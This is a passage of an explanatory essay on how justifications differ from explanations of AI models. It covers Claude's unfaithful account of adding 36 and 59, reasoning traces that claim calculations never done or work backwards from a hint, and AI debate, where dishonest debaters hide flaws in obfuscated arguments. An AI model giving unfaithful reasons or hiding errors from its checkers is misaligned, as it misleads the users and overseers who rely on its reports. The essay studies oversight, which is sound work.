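# How justifications help users judge when an AI model is likely to be wrong, and how they differ from explanations of the model

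## What separates an answer, an explanation of the model and a justification?

A justification gives reasons or evidence that an AI model's answer is right. An explanation of the model describes what caused it to give that answer, such as which parts of the input mattered or which internal computations ran. People often confuse the two because both answer the question "why?". The difference matters because AI models make mistakes, and users often have to decide whether to accept an answer without knowing the truth.

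Many of the models people now consult are language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text, a fragment at a time. Developers train these programs rather than writing their rules by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program predicts human writing well, and further training makes it useful in conversation. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are both language models. Older kinds of AI include classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories (tumour or no tumour), and expert systems, which apply rules that people wrote by hand. An answer is whatever a model outputs in reply to the user's question, whether a number, a label, a diagnosis or a recommendation, and it may come with further material. For all these kinds of AI, researchers want to know whether that material helps users tell right answers from wrong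 ones or only makes them accept more of both.

### The sum 36 + 59

A simple sum illustrates the difference. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model answers 95 without writing out any working. The researchers built a stand-in for the model from about 30 million "features", components that often respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features switched on which others between the question and the answer.

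The researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, as features for something near 36 plus something near 60 feed into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path deals only with last digits. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 trigger what amounts to an entry in a memorised addition table, which gives a sum ending in 5. The two results then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

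The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Children learn that method at school, but the trace shows a different one. When they traced the sum again within this longer conversation, the researchers found the same features as before.

So Claude's reply is false as an explanation of the model, but it is about as good as a justification can be. Six and nine make 15, the 5 goes in the ones column, and three plus five plus the carried one makes nine. Whatever happened inside the model, anyone who can do column addition can follow those steps and be certain that the answer is 95. The same steps would have shown the mistake if Claude had answered 85.

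The true account of how Claude reached 95 is much less useful than carrying the one for checking whether 95 is right. Suppose a user learns that the model estimated a total of about 92 and separately worked out that the last digit is 5. That doesn't prove the answer, because the method works only if the estimate is within about five of the real sum, and she can't confirm that without doing some arithmetic herself. But it does give her a hint about other sums, which the proof by carrying the one doesn't, since Claude should make mistakes where its estimates are poor.

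Lindsey and colleagues point to training to explain why a model would describe a method it did not use. The model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions of it, but it learned to add through a separate process, in which training shaped its internal circuits directly. Nothing in that process required the description to match the circuits.

The traced account could also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the stand-in only approximates the real model. They did test the last-digit path, though. The model used the same 6-plus-9 feature to complete a journal article's year of publication in a citation. When they replaced it with a 9-plus-9 feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests.

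Other models seem to add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating the helices of the two numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports evidence that largely independent circuits handle each digit position and that separate machinery probably handles carries. "I carried the one" may describe some of those models more accurately than it describes Claude, but it justifies the answer 95 equally well whichever model writes it.

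### Causes and grounds

Long before computers existed, philosophers distinguished the reasons that led someone to a belief or decision from the reasons that make it correct. Suppose a juror votes to convict because she dislikes the defendant's face, and afterwards cites the fingerprints on the safe. Her dislike explains her vote, while the fingerprints, if they are real, justify the verdict. If another juror voted to convict because of those fingerprints, they would both explain his vote and justify the verdict.

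Such overlap is common, which is probably why people confuse the two notions. The reasons a competent and honest person gives are often the ones that led them to their answer, so a listener can assume that a justification is also an explanation. The 36 + 59 exchange shows that this assumption can fail for a language model even when the problem is trivial, the answer is correct and there is no motive to mislead.

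Testing an explanation means examining whoever or whatever made the decision, while testing a justification means examining the subject, such as the safe, the arithmetic or the patient. Almost no one can test an explanation of a language model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research on Claude, reports that it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. Testing a justification can take seconds for a sum, but for a diagnosis it can require years of medical training.

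### Reasoning traces

Many current language models write at some length before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or "chain of thought", often improves the answer.

Claude gave its account of 36 + 59 after it had answered, so the account could not have caused the answer. A trace can, because the model writes it before the answer and everything the model writes becomes input for the next fragment. If the model writes a carried 1 on one line, it can use that 1 on the next. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer, so a trace is a record of how the model reached its answer only if it is faithful. Text can be well written, logical and entirely correct but still unfaithful.

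Anthropic gives an example of each sort. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its trace was faithful, because the researchers found internal features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it cannot easily compute, Claude sometimes claimed in its trace to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model. When the user supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted value. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so they may have missed a calculation in the cosine case.

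A trace can also be partly faithful. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo-3, which has released copies from successive stages of training. Dalton let the model write out its working, then replayed the text while blocking the model's access to one piece at a time, and measured how far its predictions shifted for later steps and for the answer. Blocking a statement that applied a carry caused larger shifts in the two later stages of training than in the first. Blocking a restatement of the problem or formatting did little at any stage. So some of the written carries influenced the computation that followed. Dalton concludes that traces are more likely to be faithful where they have this influence, but does not call them faithful as a whole, and cites earlier work in which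 a hint changed a model's answer and the trace never mentioned the hint.

Dalton's other experiment bears on traces as justifications, though Dalton does not describe it that way. Each saved version of the model received traces that the other versions had written and then gave a final answer. Traces from the fully trained version raised the accuracy of every version that read them. The readers were other models, not people, but the result shows that a trace can be more or less useful to a reader who did not write it, which matters when judging the trace as a justification.

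A trace can therefore serve as an explanation or a justification, but each use needs its own test. Treating it as an explanation assumes that these steps produced the answer, which a reader can't confirm by reading them more closely. To test it as a justification, a reader who knows enough about the subject can check whether each step is true and whether the conclusion follows. The traced evidence against Claude's cosine working is a direct problem for anyone treating that working as an explanation, whereas someone checking it as a justification could have caught a wrong value with a calculator.

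### Rules, and the reasons behind them

The distinction entered AI through medical software. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections and stored its knowledge as if-then rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the program's makers, traces its explanations to a debugging aid. When MYCIN asked a question, typing RULE displayed the rule that had prompted it, at first in the programming language LISP and later in English. A later version let the doctor type WHY repeatedly to climb the chain of reasoning towards the program's main goal, or HOW to go down its branches.

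Such displays were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because they showed the rule the program was applying, but they gave no grounds for believing the rule. MYCIN's makers called the missing part "support knowledge", meaning the mechanism or association that makes a rule's conclusion follow from its condition. They felt its absence most in teaching, because students, unlike experienced doctors, don't already know most of the rules and need more than a reminder.

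William Swartout wanted a program to be able to justify its advice. He worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked Swartout questions as they used it. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, which it could answer by translating its own code into English. Others asked questions such as why anyone would want to reduce the dose temporarily, which the program couldn't answer because its code didn't contain the reasons.

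*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, a 1981 paper by Swartout, shows how wide the gap was with sample outputs from two programs. After learning that a patient had myxedema, a thyroid condition, the older program reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, added myxedema to one list and removed it from another. The report was accurate, but several of the steps were only record-keeping. A doctor could read all of it without learning why the thyroid mattered, and might not even be sure that the dose was about to go down. When a user asked Swartout's new system, XPLAIN, why it wanted the patient's potassium level, it replied that low potassium makes the heart more likely to take its pace from the wrong place, that this can cause a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis has the same effect. The program therefore lowers the dose when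 potassium is low, and a cardiologist can agree or disagree with that reasoning.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, defines justifications as explanations of why a system's actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". He compares older programs to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The cake comes out well, but the cook can't defend the recipe. The programmer once knew the reasons, but the program could run without them, so nobody wrote them down. XPLAIN solved this problem by using an automatic programmer, a program that writes another program. It started from an abstract goal, "administer digitalis", and broke it into smaller and smaller steps, using a store of medical facts and a store of principles about what to do with them. It recorded each step. When a doctor asked why the system did something, the system looked up the fact and the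 principle that had produced that step.

XPLAIN's justifications were also indirect explanations of the program, because the medical reasons they gave had been used to build it. Language models have no such record. When a language model gives a pharmacological reason for a dose, it writes new text, and nothing in how the model is built ensures that this text reflects the computation behind the recommendation. Swartout's problem was a shortage of reasons, but a language model can produce any number of them on demand, as easily for a wrong dose as for a right one.

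### Persuading auditors

Swartout wanted users to be able to catch errors. He pointed out that expert systems rely on rules of thumb, which work in most cases but can fail in unusual ones, so a doctor who doubts the advice should be able to ask for the method and the reasons behind it. MYCIN's developers also wanted explanations to allow this scrutiny, but their list of purposes included acceptance and persuasion as well. These goals can conflict, because a text that persuades doctors to follow good advice may also persuade them to follow bad advice.

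The best-known early experiment, by Ye and Johnson (1995), measured persuasion. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system could supply a trace of its inference steps, a justification giving the rationale for them, or an account of its overall strategy. Ye and Johnson called all three "explanations". The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification did the most to change their attitudes towards the system.

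Ye and Johnson's study found that justifications made auditors more likely to accept conclusions, but not that they helped auditors judge which conclusions were sound. Acceptance could rise because auditors recognised sound conclusions as sound, or because reasons made every conclusion look better, including weak ones. Measuring acceptance alone can't distinguish the two. The sample was also small, at twenty auditors. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to carry over to other fields where decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields, an unwarranted rise in acceptance would do the most harm and be hardest to notice.

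Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, measured whether people could correctly decide if a prediction was accurate, which is closer to what a user needs. They generated justifications in ordinary language for people with no expertise in machine learning, drawing on knowledge of the subject. These justifications significantly helped participants decide correctly, and participants also reported more satisfaction with them. The first result is the one that matters here, because satisfaction could have risen without people judging predictions any better.

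### Two words, several meanings

By then, machine learning researchers had drawn this distinction. Biran and Cotton (2017) surveyed the field in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. Miller (2018) adopted their definition in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read review of philosophical and psychological research on how people explain things to each other. By that definition, a justification tells someone why a decision is good and need not describe how the decision was made. Miller describes explainable AI as revealing the causes of a decision, but adds that people rarely want all of them. They pick out one or two, usually to answer why this happened rather than some particular other thing. So even a faithful explanation omits most of the causes, as "it estimated the size and fixed the last digit" omits most of what happened inside Claude.

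Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make almost the same distinction in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, but for a different purpose. They are concerned with people affected by automated decisions, such as applicants refused a loan. On their account, an explanation reports what actually happened in the process and succeeds if the recipient understands it. A justification gives reasons why the decision is legitimate and succeeds if the recipient can accept those reasons, even when the outcome is unwelcome. "Your income is below our threshold" explains a refusal, but the applicant may still ask why the threshold is fair. A justification has to address that question, for instance by describing how the lender set the threshold to keep borrowers out of debts they could not afford.

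They divide both explanations and justifications into four models, according to what each appeals to. The technical model appeals to scientific and technical correctness, the norm-oriented model to laws or moral standards, and the expressive model to motives and values. In the communicative model, the parties exchange arguments. Explanations and justifications can differ even within a single model. A norm-oriented explanation reports the norms the designers actually followed, while a norm-oriented justification may cite a norm that nobody had in mind at the time. Their case study is Parcoursup, the French platform for university admissions. Its technical help for users centres on the algorithm's design, but rejected applicants want to know why a good student did not get a place, and accurate information about the system doesn't answer that question.

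Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge that a justification can hide the real reason for a decision. They imagine a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company can say that it hires locally to support the local economy, a reason many people would accept, while the rule keeps out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. In a discrimination dispute, the hidden reason is decisive because the actual motive is part of what makes the decision wrong. By contrast, the answer to 36 + 59 is 95 regardless of what produced it. An unfaithful justification therefore matters more when the user is asking whether the decision-maker acted properly than when the user is asking whether an answer is true.

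Other sources use these terms more loosely. *Asking Why in AI* opens with the common definition of an explanation as "a reason or justification" for an action or belief, which merges the two. Swartout, and Ye and Johnson, treat justification as one type of explanation. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 panel, calls a system's decisions "justified" if the system has passed adequate tests and behaves reliably, much as patients trust a prescription drug without knowing how it works. A good test record gives users reason to expect that most answers are right, but it can't show them which ones are wrong. The law doesn't settle the vocabulary either, since the European Union's AI Act calls for comprehensible explanations but never defines the word, as Tajouri and colleagues point out.

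From here on, "explanation of the model" means an account of what caused the answer, and only such an account can be faithful or unfaithful. Feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, is an explanation in this sense. "Justification" means reasons or evidence that the answer is right, whether or not they helped produce it. Claude's carried 1 and XPLAIN's remarks about potassium are examples. The term includes bad reasons as well as good ones, because users meet both and have to tell them apart. Legitimacy in Tajouri and colleagues' sense is a separate matter. A reasoning trace counts as an explanation or a justification depending on whether someone uses it to learn what the model did or to check the answer.

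## Why might a justification give away a wrong answer?

Valid reasoning from true facts never leads to a false conclusion. So if a model's answer is wrong, any argument offered as proof of it must contain a mistake in the facts or the reasoning. A reader who knows the subject can catch the wrong answer by spotting that mistake. For example, anyone who can do column addition would spot the missing carry in work that gives 85 as the answer to 36 + 59.

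Some philosophers argue for "justifiability", an AI system's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct, partly because a justification can expose a wrong answer. They imagine a system with two models. The first is a black box, a model whose workings nobody can follow, and it makes a recommendation. The second is trained on the relevant subject and writes an argument for that recommendation. It has no access to how the first model reached its answer, so its argument is purely a justification. When the recommendation is wrong, they expect the argument to contain invented evidence, a bad inference or a telling omission. They also cite evidence that language models make up more facts when asked to defend a falsehood.

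In one of their examples, Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but with nausea, mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. His doctor, Susan, leans towards treatment, but the AI recommends palliative care. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it. Susan has his background in her notes but has overlooked what it implies. If she knows only that the AI is very reliable, she can recheck her reasoning, find nothing wrong, and still not know which of them is mistaken. A justification that mentions food would show her that the mistake is hers. An explanation of the model might do harm here. It would show that Dave's ethnic group influenced the recommendation, and he might then reject good advice because it looked like prejudice.

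### How much a flaw tells the reader

A justification can help a reader judge an answer only if it looks sound more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong. If it looks sound equally often in both cases, it doesn't help, however good the text is.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its justifications look sound to a particular reader for 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they aren't outlandish. Out of 1,000 answers, the reader would see this:

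| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification looks sound | 760 | 120 | 86% |
| Justification has a visible flaw | 40 | 80 | 33% |

When an answer has an 80% chance of being right, a visible flaw in its justification lowers that chance to about 33%, while a justification that looks sound raises it only to about 86%. A flaw is the stronger evidence because flaws appear in 40% of justifications for wrong answers and only 5% of those for right ones. Most justifications look sound whether or not the answer is right, so finding no flaw is weak evidence.

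The same calculation works for any figures if the reader uses odds:

odds of being right, after reading = odds before × (rate of sound-looking justifications among right answers ÷ rate among wrong answers)

Here the odds that the answer is right start at 4 to 1 and rise to about 6.3 to 1 if the reader finds no flaw in the justification. If the reader finds a flaw, they use the rates of flawed justifications instead, and the odds fall to 1 to 2.

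A user who accepts every answer unless she spots a flaw in the justification will accept 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The justifications do help her tell them apart, since with the answers alone she could only have accepted everything or guessed. But she still accepts 120 of the 200 wrong answers.

The odds also help with a puzzle that defenders of justifiability set themselves, which is whether a user should always side with the more accurate of two systems when they disagree. System A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. The defenders say the choice depends on B's reasons, which may demonstrate that this is one of the 1% of cases where A is wrong.

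A justification can make the less accurate system, B, the better bet, but only if it is extremely good. Suppose both systems answer yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds are about 25 to 1 that A is right. If B's justifications are like those in the table, a sound-looking one raises the chance that B is right from about 4% to about 6%. To make B the better bet, B would have to give sound-looking justifications about 25 times as often when it is right as when it is wrong. A short proof that the reader can check line by line meets that standard, but an ordinary paragraph of plausible medical reasoning almost certainly doesn't.

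### Bad reasons for right answers, good reasons for wrong ones

Any purported proof of a false conclusion must contain an error, though an argument for a true conclusion can contain one too. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

This matters most when the model is very reliable. If a model is right 99% of the time and the other figures stay the same, about 50 right answers and 4 wrong ones out of 1,000 will have a visibly flawed justification. An answer with a flawed justification is then still about 93% likely to be right, so a user who rejected all such answers would reject about twelve right answers for every wrong one she avoided. She would do better to treat the flaw as a reason to look further.

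The other difficulty is that most answers people want from a model aren't the conclusions of proofs. A doctor can reason impeccably from accurate test results to the common illness that fits them, and the patient can turn out to have a rare one that fits them too. A reader would find no error in the reasoning, because the evidence pointed to the wrong illness. Defenders of justifiability allow that a decision may count as correct partly because the available evidence supports it. This reduces the problem by changing what "correct" means, but the patient has still been misdiagnosed. So the justification for a wrong answer is certain to contain an error only in arithmetic and proofs, and merely tends to contain one in medicine, law or forecasting. In those fields, the sign of a wrong answer is more likely to be something the model left out, which a reader can't find by checking only what the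 justification says.

People are not perfect reasoners, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer may convince them to accept it when they would otherwise have hesitated. Defenders of justifications reply that whether a justification gives genuine reasons is a separate question from whether people can recognise them. They also say that developers should make systems reliable as well as justifiable, so that fewer bogus justifications reach anyone, and that people find errors in other people's reasoning more easily than in their own, which is why journals use peer review.

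The first reply is correct but offers no practical help, since users aren't protected from errors they can't recognise. The benefit in the second is fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones are no easier to spot. Only the third concerns whether users can detect errors, and it is a psychological claim that requires experiments with readers to settle.

### Errors that nobody can find

Even a perfect reasoner can fail to find an error if the argument is long enough. Researchers found this problem while studying AI debate, a proposal for checking answers that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right. Each can challenge a step in the other's argument, then a step within that step, until the dispute is small enough for a human judge to settle. Researchers hoped the honest side could always steer the debate to the flaw.

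In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people playing both sides. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which they called an obfuscated argument. A justification for a wrong answer therefore often fails to give it away.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its prime factors. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that it has none picks a suitable number X and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but she can't tell which without information about the factors that nobody can work out. If she picks one half, her opponent splits it in two again, and almost every range she checks will contain no factor.

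Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They worry more about ordinary questions. They had been using physics problems, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, and as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every one. The debater starts with a claim that supports her answer and is probably true if the answer is right, but only about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She asserts the claim, argues that it implies the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough rounds, she is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to argue for almost anything. She has no reason to be evasive about any particular claim, because she doesn't know which ones are false.

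Honest arguments are often long and messy, which makes the judge's task harder. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison, and with less than half of each one expanded, there were already around 30 claims. To side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident. Experts know many things for reasons they can't lay out in steps a layperson could verify, so the honest side may have to give a long, awkward argument that bears little resemblance to how it reached the answer.

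An obfuscated argument for a wrong answer still contains an error, but a reader with limited time learns little by checking it. Suppose the argument has a thousand steps, one of which is false, and the reader has time to check 20 at random. She has a 2% chance of finding the false one. If she finds nothing, and the model is right 80% of the time, her confidence in the answer should rise from 80% to only 80.3%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a wrong one, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn its conclusion.

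### What prover-estimator debate assumes

A later design is meant to protect the honest side without requiring anyone to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between two AI systems, a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the estimator only has to say how probable each one is. The prover then picks a claim whose estimated probability it considers too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. This continues until a human judges the last claim directly. The prover earns a reward only if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward grows with the size of that error.

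Suppose the prover hides one false claim among ten, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which is false. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level down, the estimate is off by about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can find suitable probabilities using computation comparable to the prover's, though the amount needed grows steeply with the number of claims at each step.

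An honest prover, however, can win only if two assumptions hold. One is that it can answer every claim in its own argument correctly, so it can't rely on steps it is unsure of. The other is stability, which means that small doubts about individual claims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being overturned.

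One example is the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, a sixth of all studies would have to be discredited before the majority disappeared. That is a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4, and a 5% doubt about each study leaves at most a 20% doubt about the majority. An argument with a hundred steps, all of which must hold, has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could, in the worst case, leave a 100% doubt about the whole argument.

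Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an honest estimator can still beat false arguments on average when stability fails. But the prover then also loses with fragile arguments for true answers, because the protocol can't distinguish these from fragile arguments for false ones. In a July 2026 revision, they corrected an error in their definition of stability, and they say the protocol mitigates the obfuscation problem. The protocol's guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't cover each individual answer.

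*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed that last limitation for the same class of problems. It lets the second debater either object that an argument is too fragile or choose a claim to pursue. It also uses the example of published papers. If the first debater says that two-thirds of the papers support a claim, but no majority does, then at least a quarter of the papers it relies on must be bad. Checking one of those at random catches a bad paper at least a quarter of the time, and a few repeats make catching one nearly certain. If the first debater says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single bad one overturns the result, so the second debater would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the first debater loses for offering such a fragile argument.

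When each claim rests on further claims, the work needed to find a flaw still multiplies with depth. With a ρ of 4, a single attempt may have only about a one in a thousand chance of reaching a flaw five levels down. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns verdicts. These theorems also don't ensure that real models will learn to play honestly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator games and saw them settle into degenerate strategies instead.

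A person reading a chatbot's justification is in a weaker position than the judge in any of these games, because no opponent is looking for the flaw. The stability condition still applies, though. Spot checks can tell her something about an answer supported by many separate pieces of evidence, more than it needs, but very little about one that depends on every step of a long argument.

### Is a good track record enough?

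Some philosophers think users don't need reasons. Durán and Jongsma, writing about medical AI, defend "computational reliabilism", the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them gives trustworthy results most of the time. Tests can establish this without anyone understanding the algorithm. Loi and colleagues defend a related view, "design publicity", in which developers justify a system's decisions by publishing what it is designed to do and showing that it still works as reliably as when they tested it. Holm (2023) calls the idea that testing is sufficient the Validation View and argues against it, saying that clinicians need an explanation of why the system produced its output.

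A model's track record can be a good reason to trust it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) favour justifications, but they also compare track records to the clinical trials and institutions that lead people to trust paracetamol. They hold that people can trust a model without understanding it if it is both reliable and justifiable.

Defenders of justifiability reply that people also want reasons that apply to the case at hand. If a parole board refuses to release a prisoner, for example, it isn't enough to tell her that the psychiatrist's predictions are usually right. She wants to know why the board thinks she is dangerous, and if it has a fact about her wrong, she can say so.

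The two sides largely answer different questions. A track record gives users the starting figure, the 80% or 99%, and ignoring it would be foolish. A justification can give them reason to raise or lower that figure for a particular answer. How much they should adjust it depends on how often sound-looking justifications accompany wrong answers, which someone also has to measure. In this sense the reliabilists are right even about justifications, because these need a track record too.

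In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi remain reliabilists while giving weight to more than a track record. They treat trust as relying on something without monitoring it much, and they argue that being able to explain a system doesn't add to its user's justified trust in it. But a patient trusts a doctor who uses AI, rather than the AI alone, and that pair is trustworthy partly because the doctor doesn't trust the AI completely. Ferrario and Loi make this point about explanations, but it applies at least as well to reasons that help the doctor notice when the AI is wrong.

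### Does the user need to know where the answer came from?

Other philosophers think that not knowing how an answer arose is itself a problem. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who relies on an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is reliable, the doctor has evidence of this, and the prediction is true. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the doctor still doesn't know whether the cancer will return. On their account, people know something only if their belief could not easily have been false. From the doctor's perspective, his belief could easily have been false, because the system might malfunction and he has no way to check its output.

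Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, begin by asking when a person is to blame for a decision made with software. In their example, Herbert is a human resources manager at a company that uses software to rank job applicants. If the software ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race or sex, Herbert can properly be held responsible for rejecting her only if he had access to an explanation of the ranking. Baum and colleagues think this explanation should consist of reasons, especially when the person and the system disagree.

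Defenders of justifiability reply that knowing how a model works usually doesn't help users judge whether its decisions are right. Models tend to rely on proxies, which are features that correlate with what matters. The defenders cite an algorithm that American health services used to allocate extra care, which treated expected medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Someone could learn how it calculated expected spending and still not know whether its decisions were right. They would also have to know whether care should go to those with the greatest need, and whether spending tracks need. Expected spending understated the needs of Black patients, who were sicker than white patients with the same expected spending.

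The example is an odd choice because it also shows the value of transparency. Knowing that the algorithm predicted spending gave critics a reason to compare spending with illness, and the comparison revealed an error that affected a whole group of patients. A doctor who read justifications one patient at a time could easily have missed it.

The reply is persuasive for individual answers, though. If a justification gives the doctor grounds that he can check himself, his belief no longer depends on the machine alone, and he is more likely to catch a wrong answer caused by a malfunction. *Critical Engagement*, a defence of transparency in healthcare, focuses on much the same activity, arguing that doctors should assess the reasons for a model's judgement as they would a colleague's. Doctors then need reasons worth assessing, but it is less clear that these must be the reasons that produced the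 judgement. The breast cancer case remains hard for the defenders, because a forecast that combines many weak signals may have no compact justification that a doctor could check, in which case Schmidt and colleagues' worry still applies.

### Good reasons that are not the real ones

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) criticize a habit they see in research on explainable AI ("XAI") of giving people explanations that they find intuitive. They say researchers often present justifications as if they were explanations of the model. Some "explainers" use only a single prediction from the model, yet produce a picture that suggests the model relied on what a person would look at. People may then trust a model that doesn't deserve it. Freiesleben and König want explanations to help people decide whether to trust a model, rather than be designed to win their trust.

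The defenders can accept most of this. A justification misleads about the model only if someone presents it as an account of the model, and honest labelling would prevent that. Babic and colleagues compare the user to an appeals judge, who asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, not what the trial judge's true motives were. The comparison is imperfect because an American appeals court usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them. A language model can invent facts, so its reader has to check those as well as the reasoning.

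The defenders raise a harder case themselves. Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The bank's AI recommends refusal, with the justification that his score is below 720. It recommends refusing similar white applicants only if their scores are below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who sees one case at a time agrees with each recommendation and never notices the bias. The defenders answer that auditors who regularly compare justifications across applicants can find the double standard without looking inside the model.

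An audit would work here because both justifications cite a credit score. A more fluent system could cite Sam's score, the next applicant's short employment history and a third applicant's debts, and no two of its justifications would openly conflict. The auditor would then have to compare the decisions or examine the model. So the claim that justifiability makes transparency unnecessary goes too far. It is most plausible where whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how the model reached it, as with a sum or a diagnosis, and where the reader can check the reasons.

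Freiesleben and König's warning about persuasion applies even there. In the example with 1,000 answers, the justifications were useful because only 60% of those for wrong answers looked sound, compared with 95% of those for right answers. Developers who reward a model for writing what people find convincing could raise the 60% towards 95% without making any more answers right.

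## How do researchers tell informing users from persuading them?

A justification that only persuades makes users accept more answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. To detect this, researchers need a set of answers that they know to be right or wrong, and a record of what users did with each one. Every decision then has one of four outcomes:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
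|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Discrimination is the share of right answers a user accepts minus the share of wrong answers she accepts. If she accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, her discrimination is 40 percentage points. If she accepts 70% of each, it is zero.

A user's confidence is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers she considers 80% likely to be right are in fact right. But she may still be unable to catch mistakes. Someone who knows that a model is right 80% of the time, and gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong.

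*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that the four outcomes depend partly on luck. A user who knows little about a subject is sensible to accept an answer from a model that is nearly always right, but the table counts this as over-reliance whenever the answer is wrong. The paper proposes judging instead whether she deferred to the model when she could expect it to do better than she would. This is a fairer way to grade a single decision, but a user who always defers to a better model can pass this test without ever spotting an error, so it can't show whether a justification helped her spot one. To measure that, researchers have to compare acceptance rates over many right and wrong answers.

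### A hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who sees only the answers accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. She accepts 56 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, so she judges 62 of the 100 correctly. The table compares her with users who also see a justification, and repeats the calculation for a model that gets only 50 right. The acceptance rates are invented.

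| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements, 80 answers right | Correct judgements, 50 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70% | 70% | 62 | 50 |
| Persuasive justification | 90% | 90% | 74 | 50 |
| Informative justification | 80% | 40% | 76 | 70 |

With 80 right answers, the persuasive justification adds 12 correct judgements and the informative one adds 14, so the two would look almost equally good in a study that reported only overall accuracy. But the persuasive justification also leads the user to accept 18 of the 20 wrong answers, up from 14. With 50 right answers, the persuasive justification does not change the number of correct judgements, while the informative one adds 20.

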